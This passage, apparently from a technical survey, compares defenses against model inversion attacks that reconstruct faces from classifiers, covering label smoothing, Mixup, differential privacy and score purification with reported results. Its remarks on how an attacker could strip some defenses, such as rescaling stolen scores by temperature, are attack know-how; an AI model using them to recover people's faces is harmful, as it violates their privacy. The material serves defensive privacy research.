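The entries of each label still add up to 1, but with negative smoothing they are no longer probabilities, so the network's confidences can't match them. The gradient of the loss with respect to a person's raw score is $p_j - y_j^{\text{LS}}$, where $p_j$ is the network's confidence in that person and $y_j^{\text{LS}}$ is that person's entry in the smoothed label. With $\alpha = 0.1$, training raises the confidence in the right person to about 90% and lowers it if it goes higher. With $\alpha = -0.05$, the gradient is still $1 - 1.0499 = -0.0499$ when confidence reaches 100%, so training keeps widening the gap between the right person's raw score and the rest.

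Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, tested both versions. With the negative version, they trained the first epochs without smoothing and then phased it in, so that the network wouldn't settle on a poor solution early. These are the results for ResNet-152, with test accuracy before attack accuracy under PPA:

| Smoothing factor | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
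| 0 | 94.9% / 94.3% | 87.1% / 81.8% |
| 0.1 | 97.4% / 95.2% | 95.1% / 92.9% |
| −0.05 | 91.5% / 14.3% | 83.6% / 26.4% |

Positive label smoothing barely changes attack accuracy on FaceScrub, which is already close to its maximum, but it makes the reconstructed faces look more like the real people. It lowered the average FaceNet distance to the nearest real photograph from 0.71 to 0.63. Negative smoothing raised that distance to 1.23.

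Positive label smoothing increases leakage partly because it makes the classifier more accurate, especially when training photographs are scarce. With 10 photographs per person on FaceScrub, it raised test accuracy from 66% to 82% and attack accuracy from 43% to 60%. Smoothing also moves photographs of the same person closer together in the network's feature space and those of different people further apart, which gives the attack's search a clearer direction.

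An example from Struppek and colleagues shows how label smoothing affects the search. They trained tiny networks to sort points on a plane into three classes, then moved a point from one class until the network was over 95% confident that it belonged to another. With positive smoothing, the network was confident only near its training points. The search took 3,113 steps and ended 0.65 from the nearest training point. Without smoothing, it took 763 steps and ended 3.23 away. With negative smoothing, the network was confident almost everywhere, so the search stopped after 53 steps, just across the class boundary and far from any training point.

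Struppek and colleagues swapped networks between the stages of PPA to find out which stage negative smoothing disrupts. Attack accuracy was 83% with an ordinary network throughout and no final selection. It fell to 70% when the negatively smoothed network chose the starting faces, and to 17% when that network instead guided the search from the original starting faces. The final selection made little difference. During the search, the negatively smoothed network's gradient kept changing direction, sometimes pointing almost opposite to the previous step. The same instability appeared with an ordinary cross-entropy loss.

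The protection from negative label smoothing depends heavily on the network. With the same $\alpha$ of $-0.05$, attacks on a DenseNet-121 trained on FaceScrub still succeeded 41% of the time. On CelebA, negative smoothing lowered attack accuracy only from 76.5% to 72.7%.

The effect of negative label smoothing also depends on what the attacker can see, in a way that doesn't fit the rule about white-box and black-box attackers. On small CelebA images, it reduced the success of RLB-MI, a black-box attack that uses the model's scores to learn how to search, from 52% to 19%. It barely changed the accuracy of BREP-MI, which uses only predicted labels, from 49.0% to 48.7%. Struppek and colleagues suggest that smoothing mainly changes the information in the scores, while BREP-MI uses only the position of the class boundaries.

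The advice can reverse when the secret is a user's input. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) studies collaborative inference, where a device sends intermediate features to a server and an attacker tries to recover the input from them. According to the paper, the usual positive smoothing slightly hinders inversion in this setting because it makes the features of one class more alike. This is compatible with the results for face classifiers, because if all photographs of Alice produce similar features, an attacker learns more about Alice in general and less about which photograph she sent.

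### Pre-training on faces

The tests above mostly start from general-purpose weights. A company could instead start from a network already trained on a large public collection of faces, which gives much better accuracy. Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches using ResNet-152 and FaceScrub, adjusting each defense so that test accuracies were similar. Each cell gives test accuracy, then attack accuracy under IF-GMI:

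| Defense | Without face pre-training | With face pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% / 85.8% | 98.5% / 99.2% |
| RoLSS | 88.7% / 52.6% | 96.0% / 93.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 88.8% / 29.6% | 96.4% / 99.0% |
| LoFt | 89.4% / 28.6% | 96.7% / 64.8% |

When the network was pre-trained on faces, negative smoothing gave no protection and RoLSS gave very little. LoFt did best but still failed nearly two times in three. Yu and colleagues think negative smoothing works by reshaping the weights during training, and a network that already recognises faces well needs little reshaping.

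The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to negative smoothing. It used an $\alpha$ of only $-0.01$ with face pre-training and $-0.02$ without, instead of the usual $-0.05$, to keep test accuracy high. A stronger setting might protect better at a greater loss of accuracy. But a company that wants the most accurate classifier can't assume that results from less accurate classifiers will carry over.

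### False certainty about strangers

The small example with points on a plane suggests that a network can resist inversion by being confident where it should not be. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-sized face classifiers. They ran each classifier on faces of people outside its training set and averaged its highest score for each face. A good classifier should have low confidence on these faces, because none of its labels is correct.

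An undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub had an average confidence of 0.42. The average was 0.60 with BiDO, which penalises the dependence of hidden layers on the image. It was 0.88 with MIDRE, which erases part of each training photograph, and 0.90 with negative label smoothing. All three defenses made the model overconfident, although they have little in common.

Zhang and colleagues then trained eight versions of each defense with different settings but comparable test accuracy. Within each defense, the versions that were more confident about strangers were also harder to invert. The correlation between confidence and attack accuracy was $-0.96$ for BiDO, $-0.94$ for MIDRE and $-0.91$ for negative smoothing. These correlations are strong, but each is based on only eight versions. Strengthening a defense may also raise confidence about strangers and block the attack through separate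 mechanisms.

The proposed mechanism begins with the first faces PPA tries, which are also strangers. At each step, Zhang and colleagues measured the classifier's confidence in the target person, the distance to the nearest real photograph of that person, and the size of the gradient. With the undefended classifier, confidence rose gradually as the distance fell. The defended ones showed what the researchers call premature saturation: confidence approached its maximum early while the distance barely changed, then the gradient shrank and the search ended far from the target.

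This failure resembles the false positives that Koh and colleagues found with RoLSS, but searches can fail in other ways too. When Yu and colleagues attacked a negatively smoothed network, targeting people who were hard to reconstruct, the network's confidence stayed low throughout the search. The same defense may therefore let some searches succeed too easily and prevent others from getting started.

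Protection doesn't require false certainty either. TL-DMI, which freezes the early layers, reduced attack accuracy to 26% with an average confidence about strangers of 0.48, only slightly above the undefended model's 0.42. BiDO+, which adds images of strangers to BiDO's training, is a more direct test. On FaceScrub, it reduced confidence about strangers from BiDO's 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. Most of BiDO's protection there must therefore come from something else, despite the correlation of $-0.96$.

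### Turning the confidence up and down

Zhang and colleagues also changed the confidence of finished classifiers directly, using temperature scaling with a constant $T$ on the raw scores $o$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{o_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 softens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The order of the scores stays the same, so the predicted person and the test accuracy don't change.

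Raising $T$ from 4 to 35 on defended classifiers lowered their confidence about strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised PPA's attack accuracy from 29% to 84%. Sharpening an undefended classifier raised its confidence about strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%. Since the weights stayed the same, the confidence itself must have affected the attack. Softening the defended classifiers didn't restore attack accuracy to the undefended 90%, even though their confidence about strangers fell below the undefended level, so the defenses probably also hinder the attack in some other way.

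The experiment is less clear about premature saturation. PPA's search doesn't use the probabilities. Its loss first divides the raw scores by the sum of their absolute values, which cancels any temperature:

$$\frac{o/T}{\|o/T\|_1} = \frac{o}{\|o\|_1}$$

Temperature can therefore change which starting faces and final images PPA selects, but it can't change the gradient used between those two stages. Zhang and colleagues say they used PPA with its default loss. If that includes this experiment, the whole gain came from better selection. This is hard to reconcile with the stage-by-stage results for negative smoothing, where most of the damage to the attack occurred during the search. The experiment supports the claim that overconfident scores hinder PPA, but it doesn't show that they do so by stopping the search early.

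Zhang and colleagues use temperature to diagnose the defenses, but an attacker could presumably use it too. Someone who steals the weights can divide the raw scores by any constant $T$, with no retraining and no private data. They could choose $T$ by running the classifier on public photographs of strangers and raising $T$ until its confidence looks normal. Part of the protection would then be about as easy to remove as an output filter, even though these defenses act during training and their effect is in the released weights.

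A black-box attacker may be able to do the same. If the service returns a probability for every person, the attacker can get exactly the softened scores by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This works only if the service returns enough decimal places, because an overconfident classifier gives most people probabilities so small that they would otherwise round to zero.

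### The cost of false certainty

A face recognition system often processes images of people who weren't in its training data. A camera at an office door, for example, photographs visitors as well as staff, and the system usually rejects visitors by ignoring any match below a confidence threshold. If the classifier assigns near-certain confidence to every face, the threshold can't separate visitors from staff. The system may then admit a visitor as an employee, or set off an alarm by matching a passer-by to someone on a watchlist.

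Zhang and colleagues used the same test as for BiDO+, with a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine photographs. The undefended classifier accepted 19.4% of strangers, compared with 23.0% with BiDO, 27.8% with MIDRE and 97.6% with negative label smoothing.

A stricter threshold would probably help. With negative smoothing, a random genuine photograph still outscored a random stranger's about 94% of the time, roughly the same as with no defense. The poor result seems to come from a small group of genuine photographs that score lower than most strangers' photographs. An operator willing to turn those employees away and ask them to try again could block many more strangers. Softening the scores would help less, since it leaves the predicted names unchanged and gives the attacker more useful scores.

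### Mixing photographs

Mixup, a standard training technique from 2017, blends pairs of photographs and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.6, the network receives an image that is 60% Alice and 40% Bob, and learns to output those proportions. Training draws $\lambda$ at random from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, whose $\alpha$ is unrelated to the smoothing factor. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 2.5$, which puts most values of $\lambda$ between about 0.3 and 0.7, so both people are usually well represented.

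On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, Mixup reduced PPA's attack accuracy from 85.93% to 10.93%, while test accuracy fell by less than two points. Zhang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on this network and dataset, then kept it for the others. Each cell gives the undefended result, then the result with Mixup:

| Dataset and network | Test accuracy | PPA | PPDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 96.4% / 94.6% | 85.9% / 10.9% | 87.3% / 12.3% |
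| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 97.1% / 97.8% | 90.1% / 17.2% | 95.7% / 15.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 91.8% / 87.7% | 73.3% / 19.0% | 78.4% / 21.0% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 89.9% / 89.3% | 65.1% / 27.2% | 70.6% / 27.9% |

In a comparison with seven other defenses, Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, network and attack. LoFt beat Mixup in the eighth, but its test accuracy was only 75.9%. Mixup also reduced confidence about strangers, from 0.42 to 0.27 on FaceScrub and from 0.45 to 0.41 on CelebA with ResNet-152, so it avoids the problem with rejecting visitors. It needs no extra data or changes to the network.

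Mixup trains on soft labels, but soft labels alone don't explain its protection. Zhang and colleagues tested positive label smoothing, which softens the labels but leaves the photographs unchanged, and attack accuracy was 86.27%, almost the same as with no defense. They didn't report the reverse test, which would blend the photographs but keep a single name as the label, so the protection may need both blended photographs and soft labels.

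Inside the network, positive smoothing grouped photographs into tight, well-separated clusters, with an average distance of 0.06 between photographs of the same person and 0.93 between those of different people. With Mixup, the distances were 0.20 and 0.37, compared with 0.10 and 0.48 in the undefended network. Mixup networks gave the search smaller gradients and left it further from the target, but without the inflated confidence. A plausible reason is that the score changes gradually from one person to the next, so it guides the search less strongly towards either person's distinctive features.

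If the results hold, they weaken the idea that privacy requires giving up adversarial robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy on FaceScrub under input changes of at most 0.0005. The undefended ResNet-152 scored 84.7% and the Mixup network 75.6%. A network trained with AT-AT, which is designed to favour fragile features, scored zero and was easier to invert than the Mixup network, at 20.7%.

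Zhang and colleagues used only PPA and PPDG, two white-box, gradient-based attacks, with their default settings, so the results don't cover black-box or label-only attackers, or anyone who adapts the attack to Mixup. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports that a different loss and larger search steps raised attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 49% to 91% against Mixup and from 11% to 69% against negative smoothing.

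## Differential privacy in training

The defenses described so far have been tested against particular attacks, so a new or adapted attack can still defeat them. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack, including future ones. But the usual version protects individual training records, and a face classifier learns each person from dozens of photographs, so an attacker can still reconstruct a person's face without violating the guarantee.

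### What the guarantee promises

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. A training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

With differentially private training, the probability that an attack recovers a photograph from the model is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would be if the photograph had been left out of training, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and 22,000 when it is 10, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) say in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that meaningful protection against membership inference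 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 and a $\delta$ no larger than one divided by the number of records. At that $\varepsilon$, ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the training data can become at most 73% sure that it was.

Differential privacy's guarantee applies to whoever contributed a record, and it holds even if the attacker knows every other record, knows the training algorithm and has the weights. Nothing done with the finished model can weaken the guarantee, so it covers white-box and black-box attackers alike. But it limits only the difference that one record makes. If the model would have revealed the same thing without the record, differential privacy does nothing to prevent it.

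Defenders also apply the definition to other kinds of record and output, such as the scores a service returns, the links in a graph, and text.

### How DP-SGD works

The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records, and nothing limits how far one unusual record can pull the average. DP-SGD adds that limit and then hides what remains under noise:

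1. It draws a random batch $B_t$ that includes each of the $n$ training records with probability $q$.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every record in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that is longer than a set length $C$ to exactly that length. No record can now move the sum by more than $C$.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and updates the weights $\theta$ with the result.

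With learning rate $\eta$ and standard normal noise $\xi_t$, the update is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\eta}{qn}\left(\sum_{i\in B_t} g_i \min\left\{1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right\} + \sigma C\,\xi_t\right)$$

Each step reveals a little about the records in its batch, so the defender also has to keep an account of the total. A rough estimate for $T$ steps is

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

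Doubling the noise halves $\varepsilon$, and training for four times as many steps doubles $\varepsilon$. In practice, defenders calculate $\varepsilon$ with numerical methods that give tighter values.

The noise reduces accuracy because it affects everything the network learns, including what the defender wants it to learn. Large batches help because the noise stays the same size however many gradients go into the sum.

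### Two hundred photographs of one person

If the company removes one photograph of Alice, the network still learns the shared features that an attack like PPA recovers from the other photographs. *GAMIN* (2019) tested a black-box attack on a digit classifier trained with DP-SGD at an $\varepsilon$ of 2.9. It compares stopping class-level inversion to hiding the membership of every item in the class, which requires group privacy.

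Group privacy follows from the definition. If $D$ and $D'$ differ in $m$ records, one can get from one dataset to the other by changing a record at a time, and apply the inequality at each step:

$$P[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{m\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \frac{e^{m\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

FaceScrub's original list has about 200 photographs per person. Suppose a company trained on all of them with a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, which is very strict by the usual standards. For everything the model learns about one person, $\varepsilon$ becomes $200 \times 0.1 = 20$, and the factor rises from 1.1 to $e^{20}$, about 485 million. With fewer photographs per person, the guarantee weakens less:

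| Training set | Photographs per person | $\varepsilon$ for the person | Factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, usual training set | 27 | 2.7 | 15 |
| FaceScrub, as retrieved by Struppek and colleagues | 64 | 6.4 | 600 |
| FaceScrub, full original list | 200 | 20 | 485 million |

Few developers can train an accurate network at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, even for a person with 27 photographs in CelebA, the guarantee allows including those photographs to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of over 500 billion.

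The allowance $\delta$ grows too. In the 200-photograph example, the formula multiplies it by about 4.6 billion, so a typical $\delta$ of 0.00001 becomes far larger than 1 and the inequality guarantees nothing. The doctoral thesis *Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Zhang, 2021) multiplies $\delta$ only by $m$, which makes the group guarantee look much stronger than it is.

Wang and colleagues extend this argument with a theorem that compares a model trained on real data with one trained on data in which the sensitive features have no connection to the labels. If an attacker can't tell the two models apart, inversion can't work. But the two datasets differ in nearly all $n$ records, so the privacy guarantee has to cover the whole dataset as a group, and $\varepsilon$ has to shrink faster than $1/n$. For the roughly 27,000 training photographs in CelebA, keeping the attacker's chance of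 telling the models apart below 52.5% would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.000004, which means adding too much noise to train a useful network.

Wang and colleagues conclude that differential privacy can't mitigate inversion at any reasonable accuracy. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because it gives only an upper limit on the attacker's success. A limit close to 100% doesn't rule out a successful attack, but it doesn't show that one exists either. The same goes for the factor of 485 million. Experiments are needed to determine whether DP-SGD protects faces in practice.

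### Protecting the whole person

The obvious fix is to make the person, rather than the record, the unit of privacy. *Broadening Differential Privacy for Deep Learning Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed this as class-level differential privacy, and the 2021 thesis describes it in detail. Two datasets count as neighbours if replacing all the records in one class turns one dataset into the other. The training algorithm samples whole classes instead of single records, averages the gradients within each class, clips each average, and adds noise to the sum. When each class holds one person's photographs, a person with 200 therefore has no more influence than a person with 20.

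Protecting all of one person's records together requires less noise than group privacy, which has to protect every possible set of $m$ records, including sets drawn from many different people. It still requires much more noise than record-level privacy. FaceScrub has 64 times as many training photographs as people, so at the same sampling rate, the sum to which noise is added has 1/64 as many terms, and the noise is larger relative to the sum.

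More noise isn't the only difficulty, because person-level privacy conflicts with the purpose of a face classifier. Suppose Alice is class 17, and a second dataset has a stranger's photographs in class 17 instead of hers. A classifier trained on the second dataset has never seen Alice. With $K$ people and randomly assigned class numbers, it will put a new photograph of her in class 17 about one time in $K$. The definition limits how much better the classifier trained on her photographs can do, so on average

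$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{K} + \delta$$

With 530 people and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, accuracy can't exceed about 0.5%. For any algorithm, 90% accuracy requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln(0.9 \times 530) \approx 6.2$, which makes $e^\varepsilon$ nearly 500. A real algorithm would probably need a far larger $\varepsilon$. If the second dataset simply leaves Alice out, differential privacy and the classifier are completely incompatible, because a classifier with 529 classes is easy to tell from one with 530.

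Person-level privacy protects more than a defence against inversion has to. It is meant to hide whether the model can recognise Alice at all, while the company only wants to hide what she looks like. A classifier with a person-level $\varepsilon$ of 10 has a weak privacy guarantee, but it might still be hard to invert.

A company can avoid the conflict by training a network on public faces to turn any photograph into an embedding, rather than giving each employee a class. It can then recognise Alice by comparing a new embedding with the one it has on file. The weights contain nothing about her, but the company has to protect the stored embeddings instead.

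### When no class is a person

The conflict disappears in a task such as diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Thousands of patients share the class, so inverting it produces a typical X-ray of pneumonia, like those in textbooks. The private information is in the individual scans, and most patients contribute only one or a few. If nobody contributes more than three, a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 gives a patient-level $\varepsilon$ of at most 3. The conflict would return if a class had only one or two patients, as with a very rare disease.

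The loss in accuracy can also be moderate. Hayes and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They started from a network already trained on public images and used DP-SGD only for the last layer. Test accuracy was 61.9% at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, 89.1% at 10 and 91.3% at 100. Their best model without privacy reached 93.9%.

The warfarin model shows that having no personal classes isn't always enough. Fredrikson and colleagues, who invented the attack on it, also tested in 2014 whether differential privacy would stop the attack. It did only with so much noise that the model predicted doses badly. In simulated clinical trials, models private enough to stop the attack exposed patients to higher risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

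This attack works because a patient's genes affect the dose they need. Any accurate model has to learn that relationship, whichever patients are in its training data, and the relationship applies to everyone. When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on models trained with differential privacy or with MID, it worked about as well on patients outside the training data as on those inside. Differential privacy has no record to protect if the model never used the patient's data. Its noise stops the attack only by obscuring the link between genes and dose, which the doctor needs to choose the right dose.

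### Tests on face classifiers

Differential privacy did poorly in early tests on faces. According to Wang and colleagues, *The Secret Revealer* found that it gave no protection at a reasonable accuracy, and their own comparison with MID suggested the same. The 2021 thesis reports that record-level privacy mitigated the attacks somewhat but did not protect against them effectively. The thesis also tested class-level privacy on Faces94, an older set of face photographs, and Yang and colleagues say this successfully balanced privacy and accuracy.

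The Faces94 experiment is weak evidence about modern attacks because it used a simple classifier and an attack that searched pixels directly, without an image prior. Zhang scored each reconstruction by its distance from the nearest training photograph, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. For the six people listed, the improved attack scored between 0.63 and 0.69 with no defense, so the reconstructions had little resemblance for a defense to protect.

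A test from January 2026 uses a much stronger attack. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, ran the label-only attack BREP-MI on a classifier of 1,000 people from CelebA and targeted 100 of them. They trained the DP-SGD versions for 50 epochs with a clipping length of 10 and several noise levels:

| Network | Accuracy | Attack accuracy (BREP-MI) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 73% |
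| DP-SGD, least noise ($\sigma = 0.01$) | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |

DP-SGD clearly weakened the attack, but its formal privacy guarantee can't be the reason. Across the noise levels, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 3.25 million to 115 million. Even the lower value allows a single photograph to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of $e^{3{,}250{,}000}$. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees have no quantitative meaning. At these noise levels, DP-SGD is an empirical defense, like Mixup or negative label smoothing, and has to be judged by how well it resists attacks in tests.

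The cause of the drop from 73% to 44% is uncertain, because no experiment separated two possible effects. Clipping and noise may keep the network from learning fine details of each face. The DP-SGD networks also used a different kind of normalisation layer, because the standard kind mixes information between the records in a batch, which prevents computing a separate gradient for each record. The accuracy figures are probably too high. They come from 1,000 photographs, one per person, on which the undefended network made no mistakes, whereas classifiers of 1,000 CelebA identities usually score between 80% and 92% on new photographs.

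### Limits on reconstructing one record

Differential privacy gives stronger results when the secret is a single record. Membership inference has only two possible answers, so a small leak can be enough to decide between them. Reconstruction requires choosing among many possible records, so a model can leak enough to reveal membership without leaking enough to reconstruct the record.

Balle and colleagues turned this into a bound in 2022. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that an attacker succeeds by guessing, without seeing the model. If training is differentially private with $\delta = 0$, then no attack can succeed with a probability above

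$$p_{\max} = \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a training photograph of a car whose licence plate has four unknown digits. A blind guess is right one time in 10,000. An $\varepsilon$ of 5 lets an attack multiply that chance by at most 148, so the best possible attack reads the plate at most 1.5% of the time. For membership inference, where a blind guess is right half the time, the same factor gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the attack. A defender who cares only about reconstruction can therefore accept a larger $\varepsilon$ and keep a more accurate model.

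The bound assumes an attacker who knows every training record except one, has a list of candidates for the missing record, and sees the noisy gradient from every training step. It also covers someone who steals the finished weights, because they see much less.

Hayes and colleagues derived a tighter bound directly from the noise in DP-SGD. They ask how likely the attacker's best evidence could be with the record in the data, if it would appear with probability at most $\kappa$ without it. When every record takes part in every step, the answer reduces to

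$$p_{\max} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ten candidates, 100 steps and a $\sigma$ of 10, the attacker's chance can rise from 10% to at most 39%.

They also built an attack that subtracts the known records' gradients from each noisy sum, computes the gradients each candidate would have produced, and picks the candidate whose gradients best match the remainder. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was very close to the bound, so there is little room for a better attack with the same information.

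The risk of reconstruction depends on the training settings as well as $\varepsilon$. Hayes and colleagues, again with ten candidates, varied the share of records in each batch and adjusted the noise to keep $\varepsilon$ at 4. With 1% of the records per batch, the upper bound on the attack's success rate was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. With 99%, the bound was about 35% and the success rate about 32%. A defender worried about reconstruction should compute the bound for the actual training settings.

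Realistic attackers do much worse. An earlier attack by Balle and colleagues, which used only the final weights, reconstructed images from ordinary networks but failed at any reasonable privacy setting. An attack that used all the gradients but had no list of candidates began to work well on CIFAR-10 only at an $\varepsilon$ between 1,000 and 10,000.

A list of candidates suits a licence plate better than a photograph, where a partial likeness can already do harm. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, instead set a minimum on the attacker's average error. Leaving out a small correction term, the bound is

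$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{m}{2\pi e}\; 2^{\,2(h-I)/m}$$

Here $x$ is the true record, made up of $m$ numbers, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The entropy $h$ measures how unpredictable such records are before training, and $I$ is the number of bits that training reveals about $x$. The defender can compute an upper limit on $I$ from the batch sizes and noise levels before training starts. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the full distribution of images, so it covers attacks that use an image prior, unlike the guarantees that didn't cover the pixel-deletion experiment by Torp and colleagues.

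Bourne and Allison compare the minimum error with that of an attacker who ignores the model and always guesses the average image. On CelebA with an $\varepsilon$ of 16, even the best attack has a pixel error at least 51% as large as this attacker's, and at least 59% as large on a measure of how different two images look to people. The classifier was 96.1% accurate, only one percentage point below the version trained without differential privacy. At an $\varepsilon$ of 8, the minimum pixel error was between 68% and 75% of this attacker's on all four datasets tested.

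These percentages are averages, so some photographs may be easier to recover. An image with half the error of a blind guess might also still be recognisable. The analysis treats the photographs as independent, which is doubtful when a dataset has many pictures of each person. Bourne and Allison leave guarantees for groups of records to future work.

The bounds are therefore most useful for details that appear in few training examples. If Alice wears a hospital wristband in one of her 64 photographs, DP-SGD with a modest $\varepsilon$ limits how well any attacker can recover the wristband. It gives no useful limit for her face, which is in all 64. AT-AT and Mixup, which are empirical defenses, make her face harder to recover with the attacks researchers have tried, but they don't limit what a better attack could recover.

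## Altering the scores a deployed model returns

A company that can't retrain its classifier can still change the scores the classifier returns. It can remove detail from them, or rewrite them with a second network, calculated noise or an optimisation step. Most of these defenses leave the predicted label unchanged, so they do little to stop label-only attacks.

A classifier that recognizes four employees might score a photograph of Alice as 0.62 for Alice, 0.27 for Bob, 0.08 for Carol and 0.03 for Dan. Two kinds of attacker can use such scores. One looks for a typical face of Alice by searching for an image that scores highly as her. The other sends public photographs to the service, records the scores, and trains an inverse network to turn scores back into photographs. This network can then reconstruct a particular photograph from its scores, including one that another customer submitted,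 if the attacker obtains those scores. The papers that proposed purification, adversarial noise and private score release tested inversion only with inverse networks, so their results provide little evidence about defending against the search for a typical face.

### Rounding, truncation and returning only the name

Rounding to one decimal place turns the example into 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The customer still learns that Alice is the likely match and Bob the runner-up, but an attacker who alters a candidate face and raises Alice's score from 0.62 to 0.64 sees no change. The attacker can still try larger alterations, or look for the points where the rounded score jumps, such as 0.65. The label-only attack BREP-MI already uses one such jump, the point where the predicted name changes, and rounded scores give it several more.

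Returning only the top two scores hides Carol's and Dan's. This barely affects someone searching for Alice's face, because her score stays visible as long as she is in the top two. It should hinder an inverse network more, because the small scores for hundreds of other people are clues to what the photograph looks like.

If the service returns only a name, such as "Alice", an inverse network must produce the same picture for every photograph given that name. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Purifier* that, for a FaceScrub classifier, the average squared pixel error of the reconstructions rose from 0.0114 with full scores to 0.0420 with the name alone. On CIFAR-10 the error barely changed, from 1.4357 to 1.4414, because the attack already worked badly there.

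The 0.0420 is a useful benchmark for any defense that keeps the predicted name, because an attacker can discard the altered scores and train the inverse network on names alone. Distorting the scores further may confuse a careless attacker, but it can't remove the information in the name.

### Prediction purification

In *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020) put a small network called a purifier between the classifier and the customer. The purifier is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The defender trains it on the classifier's scores for a reference set of photographs that the classifier never trained on. The purifier learns the usual patterns in these scores and pulls every new list of scores towards them.

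It might turn the example into 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, to use illustrative values. Another photograph of Alice, with original scores of 0.66, 0.05, 0.26 and 0.03, might come back with almost the same numbers. The customer still sees that Alice is the likely match, but the differences between her photographs have mostly gone, and an inverse network needs those differences.

The full training objective has three parts:

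$$\min_G \max_H \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathcal{R}(G(s), s) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(G(s), \hat{y}) - \alpha\,\mathcal{R}(x, H(G(s)))\,\big]$$

$s$ is the classifier's list of scores for photograph $x$, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted name, $G$ is the purifier and $\mathcal{R}$ measures the difference between an original and its reconstruction. The first term keeps the purified scores close to the real ones. The second is a classification loss that penalises the purifier for changing the predicted name. In the third, $H$ is a simulated attacker that learns to reconstruct the photograph from the purified scores, while the purifier is trained to make those reconstructions inaccurate. The defender discards $H$ after training.

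On FaceScrub, the purifier raised the inverse network's error from 0.0114 to 0.0448, while test accuracy fell only from 77.7% to 77.5%. The simulated attacker contributed very little, since a purifier trained without it reached 0.0443. Both errors are slightly above the 0.0420 from names alone, so the purified scores apparently gave the inverse network no useful information beyond the name.

The reference photographs used to train the purifier have to resemble the ones customers will send. When Yang and colleagues trained the purifier for a FaceScrub classifier on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 50.3%.

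The 2022 version, called Purifier, also gives the autoencoder the predicted name, so that it can learn a separate pattern for each person, and adds random noise to the short code. Its label swapper returns some wrong names to hinder membership inference. The FaceScrub classifier named every training photograph correctly but only 77.7% of new ones, so a correct answer suggested that a photograph came from the training set. To remove this hint, the swapper picks about 22% of the training photographs and returns the runner-up's name for them. If the example photograph were one of these, the customer would get the name Bob.

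Purifier raised the inversion error to 0.0454, barely higher than the 2020 version did, and answers took 18 times as long as with the classifier alone. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that infer what a whole class looks like, a category that includes most face attacks on classifiers.

### Noise that misleads the inverse network

Random noise is a poor way to disturb an inverse network. In the *Purifier* comparison, random noise that kept the predicted name left the error on CIFAR-10 at 1.4342, compared with 1.4357 without it. Wen, Yiu and Hui (2021), in *Defending Against Model Inversion Attack by Adversarial Examples*, calculate the noise instead. The defender trains an inverse network $A$ to stand in for the attacker's, and looks for the change to the scores that spoils its reconstruction most:

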